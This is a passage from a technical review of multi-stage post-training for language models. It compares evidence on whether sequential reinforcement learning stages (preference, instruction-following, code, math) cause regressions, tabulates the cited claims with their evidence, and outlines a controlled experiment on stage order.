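NVIDIA's developers found that reinforcement learning in sequence causes little forgetting, while SK Telecom's found that training one capability at a time causes regressions. The Nemotron-Cascade scores fit both findings. The programming and mathematics stages came late and left the other abilities intact, but the preference stage on its own lowered the IFEval score by up to a third. Whether a stage damages abilities learned in earlier ones seems to depend on how similar the stages' prompts are and whether their rewards agree.

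Mixing domains in one training stage doesn't always help either. Yang and colleagues saw no losses when they trained science questions, tool use and structured output together, so they kept those in one stage. When they added other domains to a stage on very long documents, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell.

Separate stages also have practical advantages. A program can count words almost instantly, but checking one batch of programming answers took the Nemotron-Cascade team 1,172 seconds at first, and 416 seconds after they ran the checks in parallel with other work. In a mixed batch, the quick checks may have to wait for the slow ones. Separate stages also let developers choose the length limit and learning rate for each kind of task.

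The claims in favour of each approach rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using both losses throughout beats training in sequence | Fernando and colleagues | Controlled comparison, with a different stopping rule for sequential training |
| Separate training and merging beats training in sequence | Pentyala and colleagues | Controlled comparison on general benchmarks |
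| Averaging with the earlier model beats other remedies | Lin and colleagues | Controlled comparison on abilities from pretraining |
| Preference training lowers IFEval, and instruction training restores it | Wang, Lee and colleagues | Scores before and after each stage |
| Instruction training should come first | Yang and colleagues | Developers' account, with scores for one order |
| Joint stages prevent regressions | SK Telecom | Developers' account, without a comparison |

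The controlled comparisons favour methods that keep both objectives active during training, but they used small models and DPO or similar methods, and none measured constraint satisfaction. The large pipelines did measure it, but they changed many things at once. A decisive experiment would start three runs from the same supervised model, with the same prompts, rewards and number of sampled answers. One run would train on preferences first, one on checkable instructions first, and one on both together. Each run would be evaluated throughout on IFBench and length-controlled win rate.
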